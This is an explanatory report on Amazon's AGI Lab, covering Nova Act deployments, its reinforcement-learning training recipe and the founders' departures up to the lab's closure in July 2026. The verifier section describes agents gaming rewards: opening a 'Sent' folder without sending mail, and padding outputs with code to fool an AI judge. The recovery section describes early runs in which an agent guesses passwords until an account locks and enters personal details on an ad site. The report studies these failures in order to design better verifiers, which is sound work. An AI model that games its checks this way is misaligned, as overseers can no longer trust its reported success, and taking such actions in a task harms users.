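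Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet business, needed more than 90%, and its engineer said at the conference that testing called for closer to 100%. Leo's system therefore lets Nova Act work out how to perform a test once and saves every action. Later runs repeat the saved actions without using the model, which makes them three times faster. If a page has changed and the old actions no longer work, Nova Act tries the test again and saves a new version. Within five weeks Leo had 200 tests running on its websites and phone apps and estimated that it had saved 60 days of developers' work.

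1Password, which makes a password manager, also avoided depending on the model when a user logs in. It used Nova Act to explore websites and find out how people log in to each one. On the language-learning site Duolingo, for instance, the agent has to recognize that "I already have an account" leads to the login form. A separate agent checks Nova Act's findings, and 1Password's browser extension then follows fixed instructions on the user's computer. The automation startup Sola uses a supervising agent that gives Nova Act one part of a job at a time and checks the result before continuing. Sola claimed nearly 100% reliability on important workflows with this kind of system.

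These three examples are better evidence for the lab's approach than the 90% figure, because they show how companies made an imperfect agent dependable and how much work the customer still had to do. Leo had to write its own software for controlling phone apps, and Sola had built a whole system around Nova Act. Most of the reported results come from satisfied customers whom Amazon chose to quote, and the results usually don't include a comparison with rival agents or a count of failures.

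Even reliable software did not always save time. At a logistics company, the lab found that employees started an agent in the background and then watched it, partly because the moving mouse fascinated them but mostly because they feared the agent would make a mistake. The lab replaced the moving display with a black window, ran 20 to 30 sessions at once and presented the results in a form employees could check quickly. The employees then finished their work much faster.

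## How the lab trained agents

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the lab described its training method in posts on Amazon's research website. The model first learned from recordings of people using websites. It then practiced by trial and error, starting with problems that have clear answers, such as mathematics, and moving on to simulated websites. The posts explain these steps well but contain few measurements, so the best evidence on whether a step helps often comes from other researchers.

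### Learning from recordings

To record a demonstration, a person completes a task on a website and explains each action while software saves the screenshots and clicks. A model that copies such recordings learns which buttons to press, but each task's recording contains only one person's reasoning.

Amazon AGI Lab's *Scaling agent reasoning with variations*, from December 2025, describes how the lab got more training data from each recording. The model went through the recorded clicks again but wrote its own reasoning for each one, based on the current screenshot and what it had written earlier. It produced several versions. One might explain a click as part of a plan, and another as a way to check that the previous click had worked. The lab kept only the versions that stayed coherent and completed the task. It also had people talk through harder tasks, including their mistakes, because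 training a model to finish tasks efficiently can discourage it from reflecting on its actions.

This multiplied the training data without much extra human work. But the clicks were always the recorded ones, so the model never learned what would have happened if it had clicked somewhere else. Luan's main argument for trial and error was that agents have to learn this. Also, because somebody else had already chosen the right click, a convincing explanation for it was weak evidence of good judgment.

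### Gyms and "normcore agents"

Amazon AGI Lab built gyms to train its agents, which Amazon described as replicas of tools such as customer databases, travel sites and project-management software. The lab built them because the live web is a poor place for an agent to learn by trial and error. Its *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, from April 2026, points out that a half-trained agent clicks at random and might delete data or buy something for $5,000. Websites also change, so a sequence of clicks that worked yesterday may be wrong today.

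By January 2026 the lab had gyms for dozens of kinds of software, with thousands of tasks, according to Amazon Science's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*. The article also introduced the idea of "normcore agents", named after a fashion for deliberately plain clothes. These agents are extremely good at plain tasks, such as scrolling or choosing a date. Booking a vacation can take hundreds of these small actions, some on airline systems that are decades old.

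The lab designed its gyms so that ordinary controls malfunctioned. In one exercise, a calendar moved or redrew itself while the agent was clicking, and the agent had to enter the right date exactly once. In another, a drop-down menu appeared to change before the server registered the choice. Longer exercises added pages that loaded out of order and servers that sometimes returned errors. Some of the lab's staff had worked on self-driving cars, where a system that is right most of the time is still unsafe.

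The April recipe set out five requirements for a good gym:

- **Realism.** The pages, including the code behind them, have to resemble real ones closely enough for the agent's skills to transfer.
- **Room to explore.** If only the buttons on the correct route work, the agent learns a "happy path" and fails as soon as a real site does something unexpected.
- **Varied data.** An agent that practices in a shop with ten products can simply memorize them.
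- **Correct verifiers.** The program that scores the attempts has to recognize success and failure.
- **Stable infrastructure.** A gym that freezes or resets badly makes the training itself unstable.

The more time engineers spend making each gym realistic, the fewer different gyms they can build. Jason Laster, who led the work on gyms, discussed this trade-off on the lab's podcast, Making Mind. The description of the episode, *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* (2026), favors detailed simulations over thousands of basic ones. This makes sense for an agent that has to handle the oddities of real pages, though a small set of gyms, however detailed, is easier to overfit. Amazon's internal services were another source of realism. Prasad told a Seattle audience that the company's wider AGI organization used them as gyms, GeekWire reported.

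The lab published a few demonstration environments under the name Nova Act Gym. They show roughly what a gym looks like, but not how closely the gyms used in training matched real websites.

### Verifiers and tasks

After an attempt, the verifier determines whether the agent gets a reward. For the task "send an e-mail", the lab's verifier checked the gym's database. The agent succeeded if the database contained exactly one new e-mail and no unrelated record had been added, changed or deleted. This is much more reliable than checking the screen, since a page can show a success message when nothing has happened.

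A verifier can withhold the reward from a successful attempt, which is a false negative, or reward a failed one, which is a false positive. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a 2026 paper on testing verifiers, links false positives more closely to cheating because they let the model score without doing the task. The paper adds that a model can find false positives through repeated rewards alone, without seeing the verifier's code.

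Suppose the e-mail verifier checked only whether the agent had ended up in the "Sent" folder. Early in training, the agent might open that folder without writing anything in one attempt out of a hundred. The verifier would reward that attempt, so the model would do the same thing slightly more often and receive more rewards. Opening a folder is also easier than writing an e-mail. After enough rounds, the agent would open the folder every time and get an excellent training score without writing any e-mails.

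*Gaia2* (2026) describes a similar problem with a language model that judged part of an agent's work. During training, the agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which confused the judge into approving them. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

Some faulty verifiers do less damage than this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews several experiments and concludes that the damage depends on whether the model can find the fault. In one experiment with mathematics problems, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the answers the verifier wrongly accepted were empty. In another, faulty software tests inflated the training score but had almost no effect on the model's accuracy on unseen problems.

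The lab thought most of what an agent learns comes from well-designed tasks. "Buy a shirt" is a poor task because almost any shirt would satisfy it. The lab preferred "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M", which makes the agent search, filter, compare prices across several pages and check the details before it buys. A program can also easily verify the purchase by looking up the right shirt in the gym's database.

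Much office work cannot be checked this way. In *Perception Agents*, a talk for the lab that July, Barth (2026) still called making agents reliable at such work an open problem. The lab's method was therefore best suited to tasks whose results are clearly recorded in a database, such as placing orders, making bookings and updating customer records.

### Updating the model

A web task can take hundreds of steps, and the agent often gets no reward until the end. In a common training method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The lab did not publish its exact algorithm, but it described problems that affect most methods of this kind.

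One mismatch arises because developers use separate programs to generate attempts and update the model. Generating attempts often takes most of the time, so they use a faster program for that step. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that both programs load the same parameters but round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token (a word or piece of a word). As a result, the model is trained on attempts that the training program would have generated more or less often.

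The lab recommended using the same number formats in both programs, and then correcting the remaining difference with importance weighting. This multiplies each attempt's effect on the update by

ρ = π(attempt) / μ(attempt),

where π is the probability that the training program gives to the attempt and μ is the probability that the generating program gave to it.

For example, suppose an agent can reach a page through a menu or a search box. The training program gives each route a probability of 50%, but the generating program gives the menu 40% and the search box 60%. In 100 attempts, the agent will use the menu about 40 times and the search box about 60 times. Each menu attempt gets a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and each search attempt gets 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Since 40 × 1.25 and 60 × 0.83 both come to about 50, the two routes count equally in the update, which matches the training program's probabilities.

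Long attempts are a problem because their probability is the product of the probabilities of all their tokens. If π is 1% higher than μ for each of 300 tokens, the weight is 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20. In a batch with nine other attempts whose weights are close to 1, rounding alone would give this attempt about 69% of the total weight (20 out of 29). In practice the differences partly cancel out, but a long web task can involve far more than 300 tokens.

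Truncation puts a limit, C, on the weight:

w = min(ρ, C).

With a limit of 2, the same attempt has about 18% of the total weight (2 out of 11). The updates become steadier but slightly biased, because attempts over the limit count for less than they should.

Other researchers' results support the lab's concern but leave some doubt about its solution. Yu and colleagues calculated that the exact correction could make updates much noisier than no correction, which is a good reason to truncate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, showed that the upper limit on the error from the mismatch grows with the square of an attempt's length. But when they trained a small model on mathematics, only truncation applied token by token prevented a collapse, whereas the lab recommended correcting whole attempts. Zhang and colleagues got stable training by making smaller updates after the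 model's answers suddenly became longer, a step the lab's recipe does not mention.

Failed attempts are also hard to learn from. An agent might find the right shirt and then order it in the wrong size. A pass-or-fail verifier gives this attempt the same zero as one that never left the home page, and training discourages all of its actions, including the good ones. The lab suggested giving partial credit when a verifier can check milestones. If finding the shirt and choosing the size are worth half a point each, the agent gets 0.5. The milestones need as much care as the final check, because an agent can learn to collect partial credit without finishing the task.

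Failures can be very long, since a lost agent tends to keep clicking. Suppose a successful attempt has 1,000 tokens and a failed one has 9,000. If every token counts equally, the failure makes up 90% of the update. Dividing each attempt's total by its number of tokens gives the two attempts equal influence. But each token in a long failure then counts for less than a token in a short one, so training does less to discourage wandering.

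### Why the lab favored tasks of medium difficulty

The lab also had to choose which of its thousands of tasks the model would practice. It built a sampler that tracked how often the model had recently solved each task and favored tasks with a success rate in a middle range, for example 30% to 70%.

The usual argument for this starts with the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, its average reward is *p*. A success scores 1 − *p* above the average, and a failure scores *p* below it. The average squared difference, which is the variance, is

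*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

This variance is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails. Every attempt then gets the average reward, and comparing them teaches the model nothing. The variance is highest when *p* is 0.5. The same pattern appears in the probability that a group of *n* attempts includes both a success and a failure, which *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives as 1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The table uses groups of eight.

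| Success rate | Variance | Share of the maximum variance | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 4% | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 36% | 57% |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 84% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 99% |

A task that the agent solves 1% of the time would waste about 92% of these groups, and with them a lot of compute when each attempt takes hundreds of steps. Nearly every group is useful for tasks within the lab's range.

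*Prompt replay* (2026) derives an upper limit on the improvement from one update that is proportional to the variance, but the actual improvement can be smaller. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) warns that such arguments don't prove a 50% success rate is best, although it worked best in that paper's own tests. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) found that aiming for 30% or 70% on a number puzzle gave worse results than aiming for 50%. The edges of the lab's range may therefore be less useful than the table suggests. Verifier mistakes shift the best success rate, but *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates that it stays somewhere in the middle.

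The sampler also needs enough recent attempts to estimate a task's success rate. With eight attempts, a task whose true success rate is 50% will appear to be outside the 30% to 70% range about 29% of the time. A task that the agent never solves may still be one that customers want done. The agent can work up to it through easier tasks, or the lab can give partial credit so that the attempts don't all get the same score.

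### Mathematics inside web pages

Agents also have to plan, so practice with buttons was not enough. The lab reported in its April recipe that training a model on mathematics and coding problems, without any web tasks, often improved its results on internal web tests. When such a model had to find customer reviews in a store's management system, it was more likely to work out that they would be under "Marketing" and then "User Content". A model without this training tended to keep scrolling until it gave up.

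Four days later, Amazon AGI Lab's *Portable Reasoning* described the experiments behind the lab's finding that careful reasoning in text can break down on a website. The lab put questions from standard tests inside web pages. To answer, the model had to read the page, click on a box, type its answer and submit it. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder high-school competition problems. The lab also gave the model the same questions as plain text. In another version of the web task, it repeated the question in the model's instructions to find out whether the model was just misreading the page.

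Accuracy on MATH was substantially lower in the web pages than in plain text, and on GSM8K it collapsed. The model often described the answer box and wrote that it was going to type something instead of working through the problem.

The lab then used reinforcement learning on the web version of MATH. The model had to find its own solutions and got a reward only when it submitted the correct answer. After about one pass through a few thousand questions, most of the gap between its performance on the web pages and on plain text had disappeared. The model also did better on a web version of the broad knowledge test MMLU, although it had practiced only mathematics.

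The lab concluded that the model had become better at reasoning while acting. That may be right, but the post gives no accuracy figures, so the "collapse" on GSM8K could be a fall from 90% to 60% or to 10%. The lab also did not name the model or report how much the results varied between training runs.

A simpler possible explanation for the improvement on MMLU is that the model learned how to read a question and submit an answer in this kind of page, which would help with any subject. Unlike better reasoning, that skill would be of little use on a travel site. The lab could have separated the two explanations by training another model on very easy questions in the same pages. Its version with the question in the instructions would also have helped to separate them, but the post does not report that result separately. The improvement from ordinary mathematics and coding data is some evidence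 for the lab's view, since that training did not involve web pages.

The lab later added a reasoning stage before the model practiced on websites. The stage included harder competition problems, short programming tasks, and questions about charts and tables. The lab kept the model from changing too much at once and tried to preserve some randomness in its behavior, so that it would still explore during the web training.

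The lab reported that the resulting model consistently did better on web tasks than one that had only copied demonstrations. In one example, an agent had to count the reviews that contained a particular word. An agent without the reasoning stage scrolled aimlessly and ended with an error, while the new one found the right section and narrowed its search. These results are encouraging, but the lab did not show whether the extra stage was a better use of computing power than more practice on websites.

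### Learning to recover

Gyms can be too forgiving if they reset whenever something goes wrong. In the conference talk *From RL to IRL*, Mishra (2026), one of the lab's researchers, showed some early training runs in which the agent had to enter an amount in an expense form and submit it. In one run, it entered the amount correctly but then had to sign in again because the session had expired. It kept guessing the password until the site locked the account. In another run, it clicked on a "Submit" button in an advertisement and began to enter personal details on a different website.

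A verifier that checks only the result would give both attempts a zero. But if the agent had guessed the password correctly, it could have submitted the expense and earned the full reward. Mishra therefore wanted rewards to also reflect dangerous actions along the way. The lab's earlier rule against unrelated changes to the database would catch a deleted record, but it would probably miss a correct password guess.

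Mishra also wanted agents to experience technical faults. The April recipe had treated a crashed gym mainly as a record-keeping problem, in which the lab has to decide whether to repeat an attempt, throw it out or count it as a failure. Counting a crash as the agent's failure would discourage good actions. He proposed passing errors on to the agent instead, so that it could learn to refresh the page, go back, wait or ask a person for help. That seems right for slow pages and expired sessions, which also occur on real sites, but less so for faults that exist only in the gym.

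In a later run on the same form, the agent recognized the fake button and handed the sign-in to a simulated user. It then checked that the amount was still there before submitting the form. Mishra presented this as an illustration and did not report how often the newer agent behaved this way.

### The open-source release

On May 27, 2026, the lab released two tools that coding agents could use to improve web pages. The lab's *Introducing the perception agent harness with annotation and verification* describes them as the first parts of a harness, the software around a model that gives it information and carries out its actions.

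The annotation tool lets a person point at something on a page instead of describing it. If a user circles a heading and asks for it to be red, the tool sends the heading's position and style to the agent. The verification tool lets the agent check a web page it has just built. Ordinary code first compares colors and measurements with the design rules, and then the agent tries the page as a user would, for example, by adding and deleting a task.

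The lab did not release Nova Act's model or its training code. The tools fit Perszyk's idea of agents that work alongside people more closely than the training method did. Barth argued that an agent and a person who see the same screen need to explain far less to each other. In one demonstration, she and a colleague discussed a design while wearing recording devices, and the agent then used a transcript of their conversation to change the page.

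Few people seem to have adopted the tools in the first weeks. The *nova-act-agent-skills* page on skills.sh, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, showed 32 installations in June 2026, 11 of them for the verification tool. The real number was probably higher, because people could also get the code directly from GitHub.

### World models and physical environments

The lab has no known papers on two of its founding aims, learned world models and agents in physical environments. Amazon's feed of posts about the lab lists ten between December 2025 and May 2026, and none is about either subject. The posts cover the training method, Nova Act, and other topics such as interface design and older business software. Chakraborty represented the lab at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning with *Boosting RL Solvability*, but the abstract describes Amazon's products and gives no research method.

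The lab's job advertisements suggest that its plans narrowed. One online by May 2025 described work on "world modeling in both virtual and physical environments", according to a copy of Amazon's text. A later one, online by June 2026, still mentioned world modeling but connected it with "useful enterprise agents". In her July talk, Barth used robots only as a comparison for how an agent should perceive a screen, plan and act.

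The lab may have done work on world models that outsiders never saw, since companies often keep research to themselves, but it published no results from which to judge that work. Other groups were more open about similar research. *RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a full paper on gyms for computer-use agents, and it cites several others from the same year.

Other researchers also tried world models for web agents. *R-WoM* (2025) describes an early system, WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts what each possible click would do and a judge scores the predictions before the agent acts. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), published four months after Amazon closed the lab, concluded that the benefit may be small for agents that have good tutorials to follow.

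## Departures and a new chain of command, 2024 to early 2026

By the end of February 2026, twenty months after the deal, only one of the five co-founders Amazon had hired from Adept was staying at the company. The executive who had brought them in had also left, and the AGI Lab had a new leader and reported to a new boss.

### Where the co-founders went

Elsen left after about four months, before Amazon had announced the lab. Odena and Nye each stayed about a year. GeekWire used LinkedIn profiles to find out where they had gone. According to The Org's *Maxwell Nye*, Nye left Amazon in June 2025 and started at Meta in July.

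| Co-founder | Time at Amazon | Position in late February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erich Elsen | About 4 months | Principal research scientist at the data company Databricks |
| Augustus Odena | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| Maxwell Nye | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| David Luan | 20 months | Leaving to start something new |
| Kelsey Szot | 20 months so far | On Amazon's AGI team |

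Odena may have left Meta too. TBPN Digest's *Meta AI head Augustus O'Dena resigns and signals new AI venture* (2025) reported in November that he had resigned to start a company. But the article is garbled, and in one place it names Daniel Gross as the one who resigned. GeekWire's later account doesn't settle whether Odena left either, because people don't always update their LinkedIn profiles.

Elsen, Odena and Nye, the three co-founders whom Adept had credited on its published models, had all left before Nova Act became an AWS service in December 2025. Within about a year, then, Amazon had lost much of the experience it had paid for. But about 50 people had moved from Adept, and Silverthorn was still leading the research on training agent models. It isn't publicly known how many of the others stayed.

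### The December 2025 reorganization

On December 17, 2025, two weeks after the Nova Act release, Jassy told employees that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year. In the memo, which Amazon published, he credited Prasad with building twelve foundation models that tens of thousands of companies were using. Fortune called the news somewhat surprising, because Prasad had just discussed the latest Nova models at AWS's annual conference. But the press had been reporting for two years that Amazon's work on Alexa and AGI was falling behind. In October, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein had put AWS in "last place" in AI among cloud companies.

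The lab lost its sponsor when Prasad left. He had welcomed the Adept team to Amazon, and Luan had reported directly to him, which put the lab two steps below Jassy. Prasad was probably among those Luan meant when he said that the lab existed largely because people at Amazon's highest levels believed AGI required new research.

Jassy gave Prasad's organization to Peter DeSantis, who had been at Amazon for more than 27 years. DeSantis led EC2, the AWS service that rents out computing power, when it launched in 2006. He later led the purchase of Annapurna Labs, which designs Amazon's chips, and ran Amazon's data centers. His new organization combined AI models, chips and quantum computing, and he reported directly to Jassy. Jassy saw advantages in designing models, chips and cloud software to work well together.

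Prasad's organization had concentrated on AI models, which were now one of three areas under DeSantis. The lab was a small part of that area. Jassy's memo didn't mention the lab, Luan or Nova Act, and it referred to the wider department as "the team we've called 'AGI'". Jassy left DeSantis to announce the rest of the structure, so it isn't clear whether Luan still reported to the head of the organization. Luan later listed DeSantis among the executives he had learned from at Amazon.

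Jassy also put Abbeel in charge of the frontier model research team, which builds Amazon's base model. Abbeel had helped Luan launch the lab a year earlier. He kept his robotics work, so he probably had less time for the lab. His promotion could have helped the lab, because Nova Act ran on a customized Nova model and a better base model would make a better agent. But Abbeel was an expert in reinforcement learning, the lab's main training method. If his team could train the base model to use computers, Amazon would have less need for a separate lab.

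### What the reorganization meant for computing power

Luan had come to Amazon largely for its computing power, so it mattered who allocated it. Amazon has not published how much the lab received before or after the change, so any effect has to be inferred from who else wanted computing power.

Abbeel's team had a strong claim inside the company, since many products could use a better base model and only some needed a browser agent. Amazon also had large outside customers. Anthropic had agreed to train its models on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and OpenAI had agreed to spend $38 billion on computing from AWS. According to press reports cited by Fortune, Amazon was also discussing a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which would use Trainium too. DeSantis was now responsible for both the chips and the Amazon researchers who wanted to use them. The lab was probably in a weaker position than under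 Prasad, whose main job was to build Amazon's own models.

Amazon could afford to support the lab. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* quotes Jassy as expecting about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, with AI, chips, robotics and satellites among the main opportunities. Luan had predicted that each big problem left before AGI would require a cluster costing at least $10 billion. A $10 billion cluster would have taken 5% of Amazon's 2026 spending. DeSantis also knew as much as anyone at Amazon about building one. It was less clear whether a lab of at most about 80 people, working on a browser agent, was the best place to use such a cluster.

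### Luan's departure

Luan announced his resignation on LinkedIn on February 24, 2026, about ten weeks after the reorganization, and left at the end of that week. He wrote that there were "opportunities for me to take on more areas" at Amazon, but that with AGI "so close", he had decided to spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities" (Bonifield, 2026, *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving*).

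This is a slightly strange reason for leaving a lab that he and Abbeel had set up to develop "new foundational capabilities". Most likely, his job had moved away from that work. He was Amazon's vice president of Autonomy as well as head of the lab, and since December the lab had also had an AWS service to support. Taking on "more areas" would presumably have meant more management and less research.

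Luan wrote that the decision had not been easy and that the team would be "in great hands" with DeSantis. He didn't complain about Amazon or his computing budget. People are usually polite in such posts, especially if they may later need the company as a customer or investor, so his silence about the reorganization is weak evidence of whether it influenced him.

He called it satisfying, "as the underdog", to see Nova Act at the top of research leaderboards such as REAL Bench, though Stanford's version of that leaderboard has a Nova Act model in eighth place. He also said the lab had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept" and added new research on reinforcement learning. The use of Adept's recipes is further evidence that Amazon got useful knowledge from the deal as well as people.

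But Amazon could not keep that knowledge to itself. Luan claimed that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". That is probably exaggerated. GeekWire's list of where the founders went supports the claim only for Meta, and only if Odena and Nye worked on agents there. Still, Amazon had probably spent more than $400 million on the deal, and within a year two of the five founders were working for Meta, a competitor.

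Luan wrote that he had "a bet for what's next" but not what it was. It remains unclear what he has worked on since.

### The lab under Silverthorn

Silverthorn took over the lab. He already ran its central research, so the change was probably less disruptive than bringing in an outsider. According to a 2026 Amazon article that names him as the lab's leader, he thought AI systems were already very useful when a person checked their work. He saw the next challenge as closing the gap between what businesses trust agents to do "when someone is watching" and what they trust them to do alone.

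Silverthorn also said the question was now whether businesses could rely on agents, not whether agents were capable enough. Luan had just left to work on new capabilities. The two views are compatible, since a company can need both kinds of work, and Luan had spent much of 2025 talking about reliability. But Silverthorn's emphasis on reliability was closer to what AWS needed, since it had to sell Nova Act to businesses, than to the long-term research Luan and Abbeel had promised in 2024.

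Amazon still described a larger ambition, to build agents that a company could bring in like new colleagues, give broad goals and correct with feedback. The agents would ask for help when they needed it. The customer Amazon cited, the concert platform Bandsintown, had used Nova Act for the more modest task of checking event listings, and had the agent running within weeks.

The lab also continued its research and kept publishing after Luan left. Over the next three months, it released its recipe for training agents, its experiments with mathematics inside web pages and its open-source tools, though much of that work had probably begun under him.

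### Pay and the timing of the departures

Companies often pay retention bonuses in stages, with each part vesting on a set date. The vesting dates for Amazon's reported $100 million bonus and the way Amazon divided the money are not public. Albergotti reported in detail on how the investors got their money back but gave no terms for the employees.

Pay may explain when Odena and Nye left, but it doesn't explain the founders' departures as a group. Odena and Nye both left at about the one-year mark, when a first payment might well have come due. Elsen left far too early for any normal vesting date and probably gave up most or all of his bonus. Luan left after twenty months, which doesn't match an obvious date either. If the bonus required two years, he left only four months before he could have collected it.

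Hutchinson attributes this risk to the structure of the deal. Most of the gains in a license-and-hire deal go to the founders and engineers through their new pay. Amazon could set conditions on that pay, but it could not own the employees, and its license covered only what Adept had already built. Hutchinson suggests that investors ask founders for a share of their future earnings, as Hollywood agents do, because they are really investing in "the talent, not the business". This would protect investors when founders move, but it would not help a company in Amazon's position keep them.

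### How long people stay after other deals

The best figures on retention come from ordinary acquisitions. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, reports that Daniel Kim, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, found that 33% of workers from acquired startups left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience. In *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions*, which uses US Census data on employers and their workers, Kim argues that acquired workers leave more often because most have no say in who buys their company, so some end up at a firm they would not have chosen.

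As a rough comparison, suppose each of Adept's five founders had a 33% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others. Three or more would then leave about 20% of the time, compared with about 1% at the rate for regular hires. Losing Elsen, Odena and Nye in about a year would therefore have been unusual for regular hires, but it was not very surprising for people from an acquired startup.

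The comparison is limited because it covers only five people, and founders who know each other well don't make their decisions independently. Kim's argument in *Predictable Exodus* (2019) also concerns employees who were not founders. Adept's founders had far more control over where they went, and even the other employees had to accept a job at Amazon individually. If Kim is right that choice matters, people should stay longer after a license-and-hire deal than after a purchase, but Adept's founders didn't.

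A later article, *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024), adds that loss of autonomy, forced relocation and the departure of founders can drive people away. Amazon avoided the first two fairly well by giving the team its own lab in San Francisco. It was much less successful at keeping the founders, whose departures may have made it harder to retain everyone else.

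The evidence on license-and-hire deals comes from the careers of a few prominent people rather than proper statistics. The closest parallel to Luan is Noam Shazeer, who went to Google in the $2.7 billion Character.AI deal of August 2024. He announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). He had stayed about 22 months, only two more than Luan, although Google had paid several times as much for its deal. Abbeel, by contrast, joined Amazon also in August 2024, and Amazon promoted him sixteen months later. So these deals can keep a leading researcher, perhaps more easily when the company gives that person a bigger research job.

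### A hot market or a loss of confidence

Researchers at this level had plenty of other offers. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, left Meta less than a year after joining. His pay package was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, and he presumably gave up most of it. If that was not enough to keep him, Amazon's $100 million, spread over about 50 people, had little chance of keeping anyone determined to leave.

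Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) suggests some reasons AI founders move around: many are researchers more than entrepreneurs, the leading companies build similar products, and almost any new AI startup looks like a chance to get rich. This fits Adept's founders well. Elsen, Odena and Nye took research jobs at other large companies, and Luan left to start something new. Vaswani, who had left Adept in 2022, changed employers again in June 2026 when Nvidia hired the team from his next startup, Essential AI.

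According to Axios, access to computing power and a company's chances of leading the field also influence where top researchers work. Bonifield described Amazon as struggling to keep up in the AI race, but Odena and Nye left for Meta, which was also trying to catch up with the leaders.

There is less evidence that the founders had lost confidence in the AGI Lab itself. Elsen left before the lab existed. Odena and Nye left about three months after the Nova Act preview, well before Amazon reorganized the department or reported results on whole tasks. Luan is the only founder who left after the reorganization. He may have decided that the lab would get less support under DeSantis, but he may also have stayed through December mainly to see Nova Act released. Szot and Silverthorn stayed after the reorganization, though they could probably have found good jobs elsewhere.

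## The closure in July 2026 and the move to one main model

Amazon closed the AGI Lab in July 2026, five months after Luan left, while cutting jobs across the wider AGI organization. Within a week, reporters learned that it was also winding down most of its Nova models. Amazon said it was focusing on what mattered most, but several journalists thought it was giving up on building leading models. It released its new main model on December 1.

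### What happened in July

Reuters first reported the job cuts, and Amazon confirmed them on July 22. A spokesperson said the company was "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). Amazon didn't disclose how many. It offered US employees 90 days of pay and benefits, a possible severance payment and help finding another job.

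The cuts affected people who customized models, provided data services or worked on post-training, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). In post-training, developers teach an already trained model particular skills. The AGI Lab's practice sessions on simulated websites were part of this stage.

That same week, The Information reported that Amazon had closed the lab. Amazon then confirmed to GeekWire that it was closing its San Francisco AGI site, and said that Frontier Model Research (FMR), the team under Abbeel that builds its main model, would continue. Amazon did not explicitly say it was closing the lab, but the lab was the San Francisco site, so there is little difference.

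The lab had 80 people at its peak, and some reports used that figure for the site. Amazon has not said how many remained in July or how many of them found other jobs in the company. The lab had already lost most of its founders, but probably not most of its researchers. Of the about 50 people who moved from Adept in 2024, more than a dozen had left, so as many as three quarters may still have been there two years later.

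On July 28, Business Insider reported that Amazon had put most of its Nova models into what employees called "keep the lights on" mode, meaning Amazon would maintain them for existing customers but do little to improve them.

The lab appears to have closed in July 2026, although some accounts say August. Wilkins (2026) wrote on July 29, in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, that the site had closed a week earlier. The conference page for *Agents, codebases, and teams* (Khandelwal, 2026), a talk by a member of Amazon's AGI organization, also gives July. Nothing at the lab is known to have ended in August. If the 90 days of pay began on July 22, they ran until about October 20, and AWS retired no Amazon models in August.

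### Which models Amazon kept

| Product | Purpose | Status after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Amazon's former flagship model | Basic support; AWS had scheduled its end for September 14 |
| Nova 2 Omni | High-end model, in preview since December 2025 | Basic support; no end date announced |
| Nova Canvas | Generating images | Basic support; ended September 30 |
| Nova Reel | Generating video | Basic support; ended September 30 |
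| Nova 2 Lite | Fast, inexpensive reasoning | Kept |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Speech | Kept |
| Nova Forge | Letting companies build customized models | Kept |
| Nova Act | Operating web browsers | Kept |

AWS had set the September dates about four months before Amazon closed the lab, which makes these changes look less like a sudden reaction to a failed strategy. AWS declared Premier a legacy model on March 13, and Canvas and Reel on March 30, according to its *Model lifecycle*. New customers can't use a legacy model, and existing ones get at least six months to move to another. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, an autumn version of the schedule, confirms that Canvas and Reel had ended but no longer mentions Premier.

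Premier was also an obvious model to drop. Amazon's technical report *Amazon Nova 2 Family of Models* stated that the much smaller Nova 2 Lite already beat it on multi-step problems and agent work, at a seventh of the cost and up to five times the speed.

Canvas and Reel are different, because Amazon seems to have left image and video generation without offering a replacement. The three models AWS named on its Nova page in August handled text, speech and data search. One was Nova 2.5 Sonic, so Amazon was still improving its speech model. Amazon also kept Nova 2 Lite, so Wilkins's claim that it had put its text models on hold too was true of only some of them.

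Amazon's browser agent, Nova Act, depends on Nova 2 Lite, which gave the company another reason to keep the model. Amazon has not said which team took over Nova Act after the lab closed.

### The case that Amazon left the race

In July, The Next Web argued that Amazon had stopped competing to build the most capable models and had never led in that field. It said that Amazon's own models had made little difference to the market and that the people in charge of them had left. Amazon would now earn its money from AWS, which supplies computing for other developers' models, and from agents for businesses. It would rely on Anthropic, in which it had invested tens of billions of dollars, for the most capable models. Wilkins was harsher, calling Amazon's language models a bust.

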